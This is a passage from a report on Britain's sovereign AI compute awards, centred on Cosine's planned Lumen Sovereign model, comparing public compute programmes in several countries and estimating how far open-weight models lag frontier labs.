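By the rough estimate given earlier, Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took about 47 times as much compute as Cosine would get at 40%. Cosine also wants its model to do much more than write code. Cosine may still produce a useful specialist model, especially for old programming languages that larger companies neglect, but it is unlikely to produce a close rival to the leading labs' newest models with this much compute.

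Others doubt that the company is big enough. An article listed in Cosine's *Newsroom*, "Can a 30-person start-up build Britain's answer to OpenAI?", puts its funding at just $15 million. The small staff is a weaker objection than the funding, since Arcee's core team was less than half that size. But Arcee also had outside help, and it spent $20 million on its models, more than Cosine had raised in total. At $2 to $5 per GPU-hour, the computing time in Cosine's plan would be worth only $1 million to $2.5 million.

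### Which model Cosine is starting from

Upcycling needs a trained model's parameters, which an architecture alone doesn't have. Cosine's June plan also includes "continual pre-training" and "lightweight instruction recovery", which likewise suggest that it starts from an existing model. Instruction recovery would restore the model's ability to follow instructions after training had partly eroded it.

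Yet Tech.eu reported at the time of the announcement that Cosine would develop Lumen Sovereign with its own data, rather than adapt an existing open-source checkpoint. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters.)

Training from scratch looks very unlikely given Cosine's own numbers. Kimi K2 has fewer active parameters than the planned model and was trained on at least six times as many tokens as Cosine's compute allows. The starting model must also have been large. For each token, the planned model would leave about 951 billion parameters unused across 186 to 250 inactive experts, so each expert would have between 3.8 and 5.1 billion parameters. If Cosine began with 128 experts of the same size, the starting model had roughly 510 to 670 billion parameters. Pre-training such a model on as much text as Kimi K2 would take several times Cosine's total compute.

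Several explanations could reconcile the two accounts. Cosine could be starting from a model whose licence doesn't count as open source, or from one it obtained privately. Tech.eu's sentence may have been about the training data. Cosine may also have changed its plan.

Cosine has openly built on another company's model before. The model card for its current coding model, *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* (2026), describes it as a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 is an unlikely base for Lumen Sovereign, though, because it already has a trillion parameters and 384 experts, more than Cosine wants in the enlarged model.

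The answer matters because Cosine promises a model "trained entirely on UK soil". If the starting model took as much compute as Kimi K2, Cosine's 500,000 GPU-hours would account for at most about a fifth of the total, and someone else would have done the rest, probably abroad. That would probably concern a defence customer worried about hidden flaws in a foreign model, though it might not matter to a bank that only wants to keep its data in its own building.

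### Progress by November 2026

On 1 July Cosine said it was still in the design phase and asked the public what the model should be able to do. Cosine's *Shaping UK Sovereign AI* (2026) repeated the goal of finishing by the end of the year. Some reports from June describe the model as already in training, but they may refer to the small trials that Cosine had scheduled for the second quarter to test the design.

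According to the roadmap, Cosine would enlarge the model and begin post-training it as an agent in the third quarter, give coalition members early access in the fourth, and launch it commercially in the first quarter of 2027. By mid-November, Cosine's *Sovereign AI you control* also gave early 2027 as the date when customers could get the model, in versions with 1 trillion and 200 billion parameters. In late November, the roadmap still called Lumen Sovereign a "planned" model. It included no test scores and no confirmation that Cosine had enlarged the model.

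The launch has therefore slipped by about three months, unless early access for the coalition counts as meeting the June target. That is a short delay for a company's first model on this scale. The amount of training doesn't explain it, since 1,000 chips would complete 500,000 GPU-hours in three weeks. The company hasn't given a reason, but it could have been waiting for chips, preparing data or recovering from a failed run.

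### Why the government pays for this

The government's case is partly economic. It wants AI companies to start and stay in Britain, and the country to depend less on a few foreign technology companies. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall argued in a speech that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. (Her figure probably counts the companies that own the chips, while Epoch AI's lower estimate, under half, counts the developers that use them.) She said that Britain should become so important in a few areas that other countries can't cut it off, rather than try to build everything itself.

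Two months later, a US order gave supporters of this policy an example to cite. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration told it to prevent foreign nationals from using them. The order was the US government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI models, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week. The company said the directive did not specify the national security concerns behind it, and described the matter as a misunderstanding.

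The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer rather than try to separate foreign users from American ones (Hazell, 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). On 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, the company said that the United States had lifted the restrictions. By 1 July it had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

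The government had announced the first of the computing awards in April and the doubling earlier that week, so the suspension can't have prompted them, but it did strengthen the argument for them. Hazell, who works at the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, linked the shutdown directly to Lumen Sovereign and wrote that whoever rents AI from abroad leaves "the off switch" with someone else. He has an interest in the policy because his employer runs the machine, but the risk he describes is real.

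It is less clear that Britain has to train its own models to reduce that risk. A company that had downloaded Kimi K2.6 or Trinity Large could have kept using it throughout June, which is an argument for running models locally, wherever they were trained. Domestic training has other advantages. Britain keeps people who know how to train models, and it could go on improving its own if foreign developers stopped releasing theirs. It also knows what data went into them, provided the developer started from scratch.

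McIntosh-Smith had made a similar case to ITPro a year before, saying that Britain could now train its own model if another country cut it off. Training one only after a cutoff would be too slow, since Arcee needed six months to go from decision to preview and the 2026 suspension lasted less than three weeks. A domestic model would have to be ready before the next suspension. It would also have to run on chips designed by an American company, so the United States would keep some influence over any replacement for Isambard-AI.

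### Whether the awards are too small

In a September letter, Cosine, BT, Leonardo and other companies asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. That is forty times the original Sovereign AI budget, although the letter also covers power supply, data centres and networks. Several of the companies that signed could expect to receive some of the money, but the scale of foreign spending supports their case. Britain celebrated pledges of £6 billion for AI infrastructure in June, while the four largest American cloud companies will probably invest around $700 billion in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*.

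Others object to how the government divides the money. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, wants a single strategy to replace what it considers a fragmented approach, according to ITPro's *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. The government had pledged a further £60 million for Sovereign AI the week before. The government's Council for Science and Technology also wants one official to coordinate the policy. It warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" and suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026).

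A public model of that kind could use far more of Isambard-AI than any start-up now gets. A team that had every chip for three months would have about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 8.5 × 10²⁴ at 20%. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimate for Kimi K2.5's pre-training, so Britain could plausibly produce a large open-weight model. Its training compute would still be well below the estimate for Composer 2.5. The training run would also take machine time from about a quarter of the year's research projects.

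Smaller awards make more sense if the goal is to help many specialised companies. Prima Mente and Twig Bio don't have to compete with OpenAI on general knowledge, and they may be able to do a lot with a few hundred thousand GPU-hours because useful models in biology can be much smaller. A million GPU-hours is a generous award for companies like these, but it is far too little to train a general model that could replace Fable 5. Giving the same amount to twenty start-ups would not bring any of them closer to training one.

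The government plans a new £750 million AI supercomputer for 2030, about when Isambard-AI's contracted life ends.

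## Public computing for model builders in other countries

Governments elsewhere get computing power to local developers in several ways. The European Union and Switzerland give them time on scientific supercomputers, as Britain does with Isambard-AI. India and Japan pay part of the bill for commercial chips. South Korea runs a contest in which the state rents chips for a few teams and drops the weakest at each review. The main new programme in the United States offers a chosen company almost everything except chips. These methods overlap, since even a subsidy scheme has to decide whom to subsidise, but they differ in how soon a team gets a block of linked chips it can keep.

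### Europe's shared machines

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and shares out time on them. These machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. By October 2025, EuroHPC had also selected 19 "AI Factories", centres that help companies use the supercomputers.

European start-ups and small firms can apply to EuroHPC for free computing time. The two simpler kinds of award go up to 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and EuroHPC aims to decide on them within days. Larger requests need a fuller proposal and take longer. The hypothetical thirty-person company would need 333,000 GPU-hours for its main run, so the simpler awards would cover only its trial runs.

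The European Commission awarded computing time for large models through a contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge. Start-ups and small firms could submit proposals from 16 November 2023 to 13 February 2024, and the Commission announced the winners on 26 June, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*. It chose four of 94 proposals, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million hours on the supercomputers LUMI and Leonardo, with 12 months to use the hours, according to LUMI.

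The largest recent award went to OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that is building open models for European languages. In May 2025 it got 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI for one year, and in December OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced over 10 million more. The December award is ten times the largest British one, but it is spread over four supercomputers in different countries, so the consortium can't use all of it for a single main run in the ordinary way. The machines also have different chips, so the team has to keep its software working on both AMD and Nvidia hardware.

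The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for four of them, and in April it raised the number to as many as five. A change to EuroHPC's founding regulation in January 2026 gave the plan a legal basis, but the EU had not chosen any sites by then. Large data centres take so long to build that a firm that needs chips in 2026 or 2027 can't rely on a gigafactory.

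### Tilde's model, from award to release

Tilde, a Latvian company known for translation software, was one of four winners of the Grand Challenge. It received 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI to train TildeOpen, a dense 30-billion-parameter model that covers 34 languages, many of them small languages that the leading labs neglect.

According to Tilde's development log (2025), pre-training began on 15 March 2025, almost nine months after the award. The company reached 1 trillion tokens on 12 May, later than it had expected, and blamed the delay on software fixes and "waiting for GPU allocations". It reached 2 trillion by 16 July and released the model in September, about 14 months after the award.

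*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the run used 768 of AMD's MI250X chips and about 1.5 million GPU-hours. That many GPU-hours would take 768 chips about 81 days, but pre-training took 123. If Tilde used all 768 chips whenever it trained, the run was stopped for about a third of the time. An uninterrupted run would have saved only six weeks of the 14 months, far less than the delays at the start added.

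By the first formula for training compute, TildeOpen took

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a quarter as much as Trinity Large. An MI250X has a peak speed of only about 0.38 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so utilisation was about 17%. (Each MI250X contains two processors that software treats as separate GPUs. If the 1.5 million hours count the processors separately, utilisation was about 35% and the chips were busy for only 41 days.)

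A GPU-hour on LUMI therefore provides much less computation than one on Isambard-AI. Tilde's 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI had the same peak capacity as about 770,000 on Isambard-AI. Later in 2025, Tilde got another 140,000 hours on LUMI for instruction tuning and 1.2 million on JUPITER to adapt the model to particular uses. JUPITER has the same kind of chip as Isambard-AI, so the JUPITER award could provide about twice as much computation as was available for Tilde's whole pre-training run.

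The published results show that TildeOpen is a useful specialist model. Tilde reports an average of 84.7% on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, ahead of Gemma-27B, ALIA-40B and EuroLLM-22B. A customer could run all three of those models on its own machines, and none was at the frontier. LUMI lists larger gains over GPT-4o, including 24% for Latvian, but calls them "efficiency gains". They probably reflect how few tokens TildeOpen needs to represent a text, which makes the model cheaper to run but doesn't show that its answers are better.

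France's Lucie 7B shows how quickly an inefficient run can use up a public award of computing time. A group led by the software company Linagora trained it on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), training on about 2.3 trillion tokens took about three months and 574,564 H100 GPU-hours. By the first formula, that training required just under 10²³ FLOP, about 5% of what the chips could have done in those hours at peak speed. The GPU-hours may include restarts and trials. Even so, Lucie took more chip time than the thirty-person company's main run would, though it required only a fifth of the training compute.

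### Apertus on Switzerland's Alps

The best-documented large training run on a public machine produced Apertus, a model built by Switzerland's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the training data and code as well as the parameters. The universities already employed many of the researchers, and the centre's engineers worked closely with them, so a start-up given only the same number of GPU-hours would have been in a much weaker position.

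The centre's machine, Alps, has 10,752 GH200s, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two dense models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the larger one took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Trinity Large and slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5's pre-training.

The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours on 2,048 to 4,096 chips, which implies utilisation of about 31%. But that count leaves out failures, downtime and the time spent loading the model. Allowing for such overheads, the team estimates that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, which comes to

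4,096 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.8 million GPU-hours.

A developer who budgeted only for the 6 million would run out about two-thirds of the way through.

At this scale, something failed every few hours. The training software regularly saved a copy of the model so that it could restart from there. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. The team balanced the two with a standard rule:

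**time between saves ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)**

The training run saved its progress every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, so a typical failure meant losing around 12 minutes of training plus the time to restart. Jobs could run for up to 48 hours, and each one queued the next once it was running properly. The centre kept spare machines ready to replace broken ones.

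Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, explain why a scientific machine needed so much preparation:

- Other users' jobs slowed down the shared storage, so training speed varied from run to run until the team moved its data to flash drives.
- A bug in the operating system kept crashing machines. Its developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps still contained it.
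- On a GH200, the operating system can store copies of files in the GPU's memory. It didn't always clear them out, and training jobs then ran out of memory.
- Heavy traffic delayed control messages on the network, which slowed communication between large numbers of chips.

Isambard-AI has the same chips and the same kind of network, so British start-ups may benefit from these fixes. Their smaller scale also helps, since several of the faults were rare or harmless until thousands of chips worked together.

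For the compute it used, Apertus did poorly on general knowledge. On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 after post-training. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size and came out nine months earlier, scored 87.5. OLMo 2, another model with published training data, scored 77.9 with less than half as many parameters. Apertus did much better on multilingual tests. On XCOPA, which tests common sense in several languages, its base model beat every other model in the comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

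A shortage of chips doesn't explain this pattern, but some choices that served the project's aims probably lowered the model's scores on English tests. The team removed personal information and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even from copies of the web made before they opted out. About 40% of the text was in languages other than English, and the full dataset covered 1,811 languages. The training method also skipped some tokens so that the model could not memorise whole passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute some of the weakness in mathematics and coding to the lack of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

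Apertus also needed more compute because it used a dense design. Marin found that switching to a mixture of experts made training 3.6 times as efficient in practice. If the same ratio applied to Apertus, it could have reached the same quality with less than a third of the compute.

### Sharing Alps a year later

The universities built the next version by continuing to train the first models rather than starting from scratch. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion, and taught the models to process images and sound. They also added the reinforcement learning that the first version lacked.

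The project received 9 million GPU-hours, but the logged production runs used about 2 million, or 22%. The rest went to work such as post-training, evaluation and experiments. The 22% share is close to MiniMax's estimated 22.6% of R&D compute spending, although the measures differ.

Xu and colleagues also give a rare record of how sharing a machine affects a training run. In the middle of the project, another user needed the whole of Alps for about two weeks, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. The three main stages of the larger model ran for 734 hours in 101 segments, averaging just over seven hours each. Training was about 30% slower overall than when it ran smoothly, counting start-up, saving and stalls before failures.

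Apertus 1.5 improved on its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, and its smaller model leads fully open models of its size on knowledge and following instructions. But the 70-billion-parameter model did little better than the smaller one on most image tests. Its continued training took over six times as many GPU-hours, even though it used half as many tokens.

### The United States

The nearest American equivalent to EuroHPC's shared access is the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since January 2024. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) groups it with EuroHPC because both pool publicly funded computing for broad access. The pilot is mainly for academic research and teaching. Small companies can apply if they already have a federal research grant, so the pilot is a poor fit for a start-up that wants to build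 a commercial model.

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in late 2025, has a more commercial side. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies, and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department announced $320 million of funding for it in December 2025, but Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, found that part of this money predated the mission, so its budget is hard to determine.

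Arcee, the developer of Trinity Large, is building the programme's first open model, Genesis-Science-1. The language model will have around a trillion parameters and be able to write and repair scientific code, run simulations and keep a record that other researchers can check. Unlike Tilde or Cosine, Arcee isn't relying on the government for chips. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the company has secured the compute itself and will do the training. The department's scientists will choose problems, provide data and test the results.

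Arcee announced the project on 22 July 2026 and planned to release the model by the end of the year. The company hasn't published the model's active parameters or token count. If they resembled Kimi K2's, pre-training would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the efficiency Arcee achieved with Trinity Large, that would need 3.7 million B300 GPU-hours, or about 74 days on a cluster the size of the one used for Trinity Large. The schedule is possible if Arcee had its chips, text and design ready by the summer, but it leaves little time for another failed start. In July, Arcee was still looking for partners who could add training capacity.

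The schedule also limits how Arcee can use the laboratories' data. On 7 August, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) asked outside groups to offer scientific data for "future pretraining cycles", with a first deadline of 14 August. Data that arrived after that date would probably be too late for much of the base model's pre-training, though Arcee could still use it in post-training or for a later model.

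The government's support may be worth more to Arcee than a few million GPU-hours. National laboratories can give it problems and expert judgements that no competitor can buy, and their use of the model would be a strong recommendation to other customers. But a company must be able to pay for a cluster before it can benefit from this support. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the department had also picked Reflection AI to provide models to the national laboratories, although Reflection had not yet released its first open model.

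### Subsidised chips in India and Japan

India's government signed up commercial data centres with more than 38,000 GPUs in total and pays part of the rent for approved users. It says the subsidised price averages about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, less than a dollar. At that rate, the thirty-person company's million GPU-hours would cost under $1 million.

The government went further for Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that it chose in April 2025 to build a national language model. Sarvam was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. In February 2026, ten months later, it presented two mixture-of-experts models that it had trained from scratch. The larger model has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Sarvam claimed that this model beat DeepSeek's R1, then a year old, on several tests.

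By the first formula, training the larger model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Even at 20% utilisation, the full allocation would supply 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times as much. Some of the chips may have arrived late or not at all, and Sarvam also needed compute for the smaller model, synthetic data and experiments. Either way, the size of the award is a poor measure of how much training a company did with it.

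Japan's GENIAC programme, which the economy ministry started in February 2024, subsidises cloud computing for selected developers in rounds of roughly six months. Preferred Elements, part of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, used the first round to train PLaMo-100B, a dense model with 100 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as was used for Trinity Large. The company released the parameters in October 2024, eight months after the round began, and described the model as competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks. GPT-4 was 19 months old by then, so even by the company's own description the model was not frontier-adjacent.

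A subsidy for commercial chips lets a developer use a standard cloud cluster instead of a scientific machine with unusual software and shared storage. The government doesn't have to build anything, but when the subsidy round ends, it doesn't own a machine that the next developer could use.

### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the games company NC's AI subsidiary, and the start-up Upstage. Their target was at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. The ministry planned to review the teams about every six months and drop some along the way. It also rented chips from Korean companies, roughly 500 for each team that needed them.

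Upstage released Solar Open at the end of December, less than five months after the selection. The model has 102 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and Upstage trained it on 19.7 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (19.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

slightly more than Trinity Large. At 20% utilisation, 500 of Nvidia's B200s would need about 73 days for this, so Upstage must have started its main run within a few weeks of getting the chips. The company claimed that the model beat DeepSeek's R1, especially in Korean.

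In the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud because its model used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, and the contest required teams to train their own. The same rule would exclude Cursor's Composer models, and probably Cosine's planned one. The rule ensures that the country learns how to pre-train a model, but it also prevents small firms from building on another company's model, which is the cheapest way for them to get a strong one.

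### Speed and constraints compared

The table gives one case from each programme. Training compute comes from the first formula, except for Apertus, whose developers published their own figure. Most of the results are the developers' own claims.

| Programme and model | Compute provided | Training compute (FLOP) | Award to release | Result at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Grand Challenge: TildeOpen | 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI | 3.6 × 10²³ | 14 months | Ahead of other mid-sized open models on a multilingual reading test |
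| Switzerland: Apertus 70B | about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 8 months from the start of the training campaign | 18 points behind a nine-month-old Llama on MMLU |
| US Genesis Mission: Genesis-Science-1 | none; Arcee found its own | – | planned for 5 months | – |
| South Korea: Solar Open | about 500 B200s | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | Claimed to beat DeepSeek's R1, 11 months after R1's first release |
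| India: Sarvam 105B | 4,096 H100s for six months, on paper | 7 × 10²³ | 10 months | Claimed to beat the year-old R1 on several tests |
| Japan: PLaMo-100B | subsidised cloud chips | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | Claimed to match GPT-4, then 19 months old, in Japanese |

South Korea's contest produced a finished model in the least time. South Korea also made its decisions faster than the EU, which announced the winners of its Grand Challenge more than seven months after opening it. TildeOpen took almost 22 months from the opening.

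Upstage had a fixed block of new commercial chips and a review in January that it could fail. It had also been releasing language models for two years, and that experience may explain as much of its speed as the contest's design does. One model per country is too few to separate the two effects. Arcee, without government help, took six months from deciding on a run of similar size to releasing a preview, which suggests that a prepared team needs close to five or six months, whoever pays for the chips.

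Data, design, post-training and the wait for linked chips held most of these developers back more than the number of GPU-hours they received did. Tilde spent almost nine months preparing after it was awarded its GPU-hours, and had half a million left after pre-training. Apertus used about as much compute as Kimi K2.5's base model but performed far worse than models trained with much less. Sarvam's main runs needed only a fraction of its allocation.

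Compute would have become the constraint if any of these model builders had tried to match the leading labs. Apertus, the largest run in the table, used about a sixth of the compute roughly estimated for Composer 2.5. A government that wants a competitive general model would have to offer far more compute than any of these programmes did, and would need a team ready to use it on the first day.

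## How far behind outside firms are and how fast they catch up

A firm with less compute than the leading labs can still match their results later, because the compute needed for a given result falls every year. The lag is the time between when a leading lab reaches a result and when another developer matches it. Most published measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models, whose parameters are private. This isn't quite the same as measuring outside firms, but many of those firms start from an open-weight model, so they start roughly as far behind as the best open-weight models are.

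### Four months or eight

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on this index between January and late May 2026. In October 2025, it had put the average lag at three months.

For each date, Epoch takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and measures the lag from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch re-estimates them many times from random resamples of the test results. It treats the open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, a threshold that favors the open model. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

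The measured lag depends heavily on when the count starts. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months before K2.6, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before K2.6, scored 153.5. Open-weight models therefore took eight months to pass GPT-5, but Epoch's method starts counting only when the frontier passes the open model's score, which gives a lag closer to five months.

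The gap also looks wider in points than in months. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

Artificial Analysis's general index shows a short lag, as Epoch's does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to find that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. But both indexes rely heavily on public tests, and a model can score higher on those if its developer trains it on similar questions or fails to remove the answers from its training data.

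*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares 9 public tests with 8 private ones. For each test, the team measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its own set of tests in advance and put the model eight months behind, at about the level of GPT-5. Some of its scores, in per cent, show where the difference comes from:

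| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | partly private | 46 | 63 | 79 |

To combine its results, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

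**probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

By this estimate, on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed only about 7% of the time.

Private tests could also make open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers often run these models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 itself and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. It still found a lag of eight months, which seems a better estimate of the lag in general ability than four months.

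The lag has shrunk unevenly. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the WeirdML benchmark, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek's R1 then followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months, in January 2025. The WeirdML team finds that the lag has grown since then. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

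AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models' skill at cyberattacks using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, which a model has to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6–7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

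### Outside firms are usually further back

Chinese labs such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba build most of the best open-weight models. They have far more researchers and compute than a typical outside firm, so a lag of four to ten months applies to the strongest followers.

A firm that trains from scratch is usually further behind. Marin's Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, by Feuer's estimate. Adding the lag of open-weight models themselves suggests a total of one to two years, and the distance to the largest models is probably greater. (This is only a rough sum, because the two lags come from different tests.)

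A firm that starts from an open-weight model loses only the time it spends on further training, which for Cursor's Composer 2 was at most seven weeks. It can make up some of the lag in its own speciality, as Cursor did in coding. But if its customers refuse Chinese models, it has to start from a weaker model or wait for a better non-Chinese one.

### How quickly the same result gets cheaper

Better training methods and cleaner data let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Chips also improve, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year.

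A follower can also skip some of the research needed to find out what works. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though public information was limited. Once a follower knows that a method works, it can focus its effort there, even if the leader hasn't published the details.

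Estimates of the overall rate differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues take theirs from a 2024 study by Ho and others, which found that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about 6 a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60.

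Suppose that the hypothetical thirty-person company can afford a hundredth of the compute that a leading lab used for some past model, and that its compute never grows. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the company can match the old result after

**years = ln 100 ÷ ln r**

A fixed dollar budget buys more computation each year, which shortens the wait. The last column accounts for this by using the factor of 1.4 for chips.

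| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Wait with fixed compute | Wait with fixed spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest British award supplies about a hundredth of that at 20% utilisation. A start-up that put that whole award into one run could therefore match GPT-5 by September 2026 at the fastest rate, or by October 2029 at the slowest.

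The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The study by Ho and others looks at how well models predict text and covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, as a comment in the online discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out. Estimates based on how quickly followers match newer models' test scores also reflect gains from distillation and better data.

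Such comparisons can give implausibly high rates. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, an eleventh as much as GPT-5. If the two scores are treated as equal, the compute needed to reach that level would be falling more than a hundredfold a year. More likely, Moonshot was already more efficient than OpenAI in some respects, or it learned from other companies' models. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 could also be badly wrong.

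Some researchers doubt that efficiency improves exponentially. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that much of the work optimises a particular setup and eventually reaches a ceiling. It counts improved data and distillation separately. The reply quoted above uses results from published models to argue for faster progress, but those results are noisy. In one of its examples, Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two later models to get the same score on a test of common sense, and nothing in its published method obviously explains why.

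Whether a saving comes from a new algorithm or from better data matters less to an outside firm than whether the firm can get it. A rate that includes distillation is therefore right for a firm that can use a stronger model's outputs. It is too optimistic for other firms, for which the slower estimates of 3 to 6 a year look safer.

### When the leaders get more efficient too

Outside firms can match a leading lab's past result and still be behind, because the leading labs use the same efficiency improvements. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of these improvements in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every developer gets better performance from the compute it already has.

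If a new method makes training three times as efficient, for instance, the thirty-person company can do what used to take three times its compute. A lab with a hundred times as much compute gets the same threefold gain, and it may reach abilities that nobody has had before. More companies can reach the old level, but the lab still has a hundred times the smaller company's compute.

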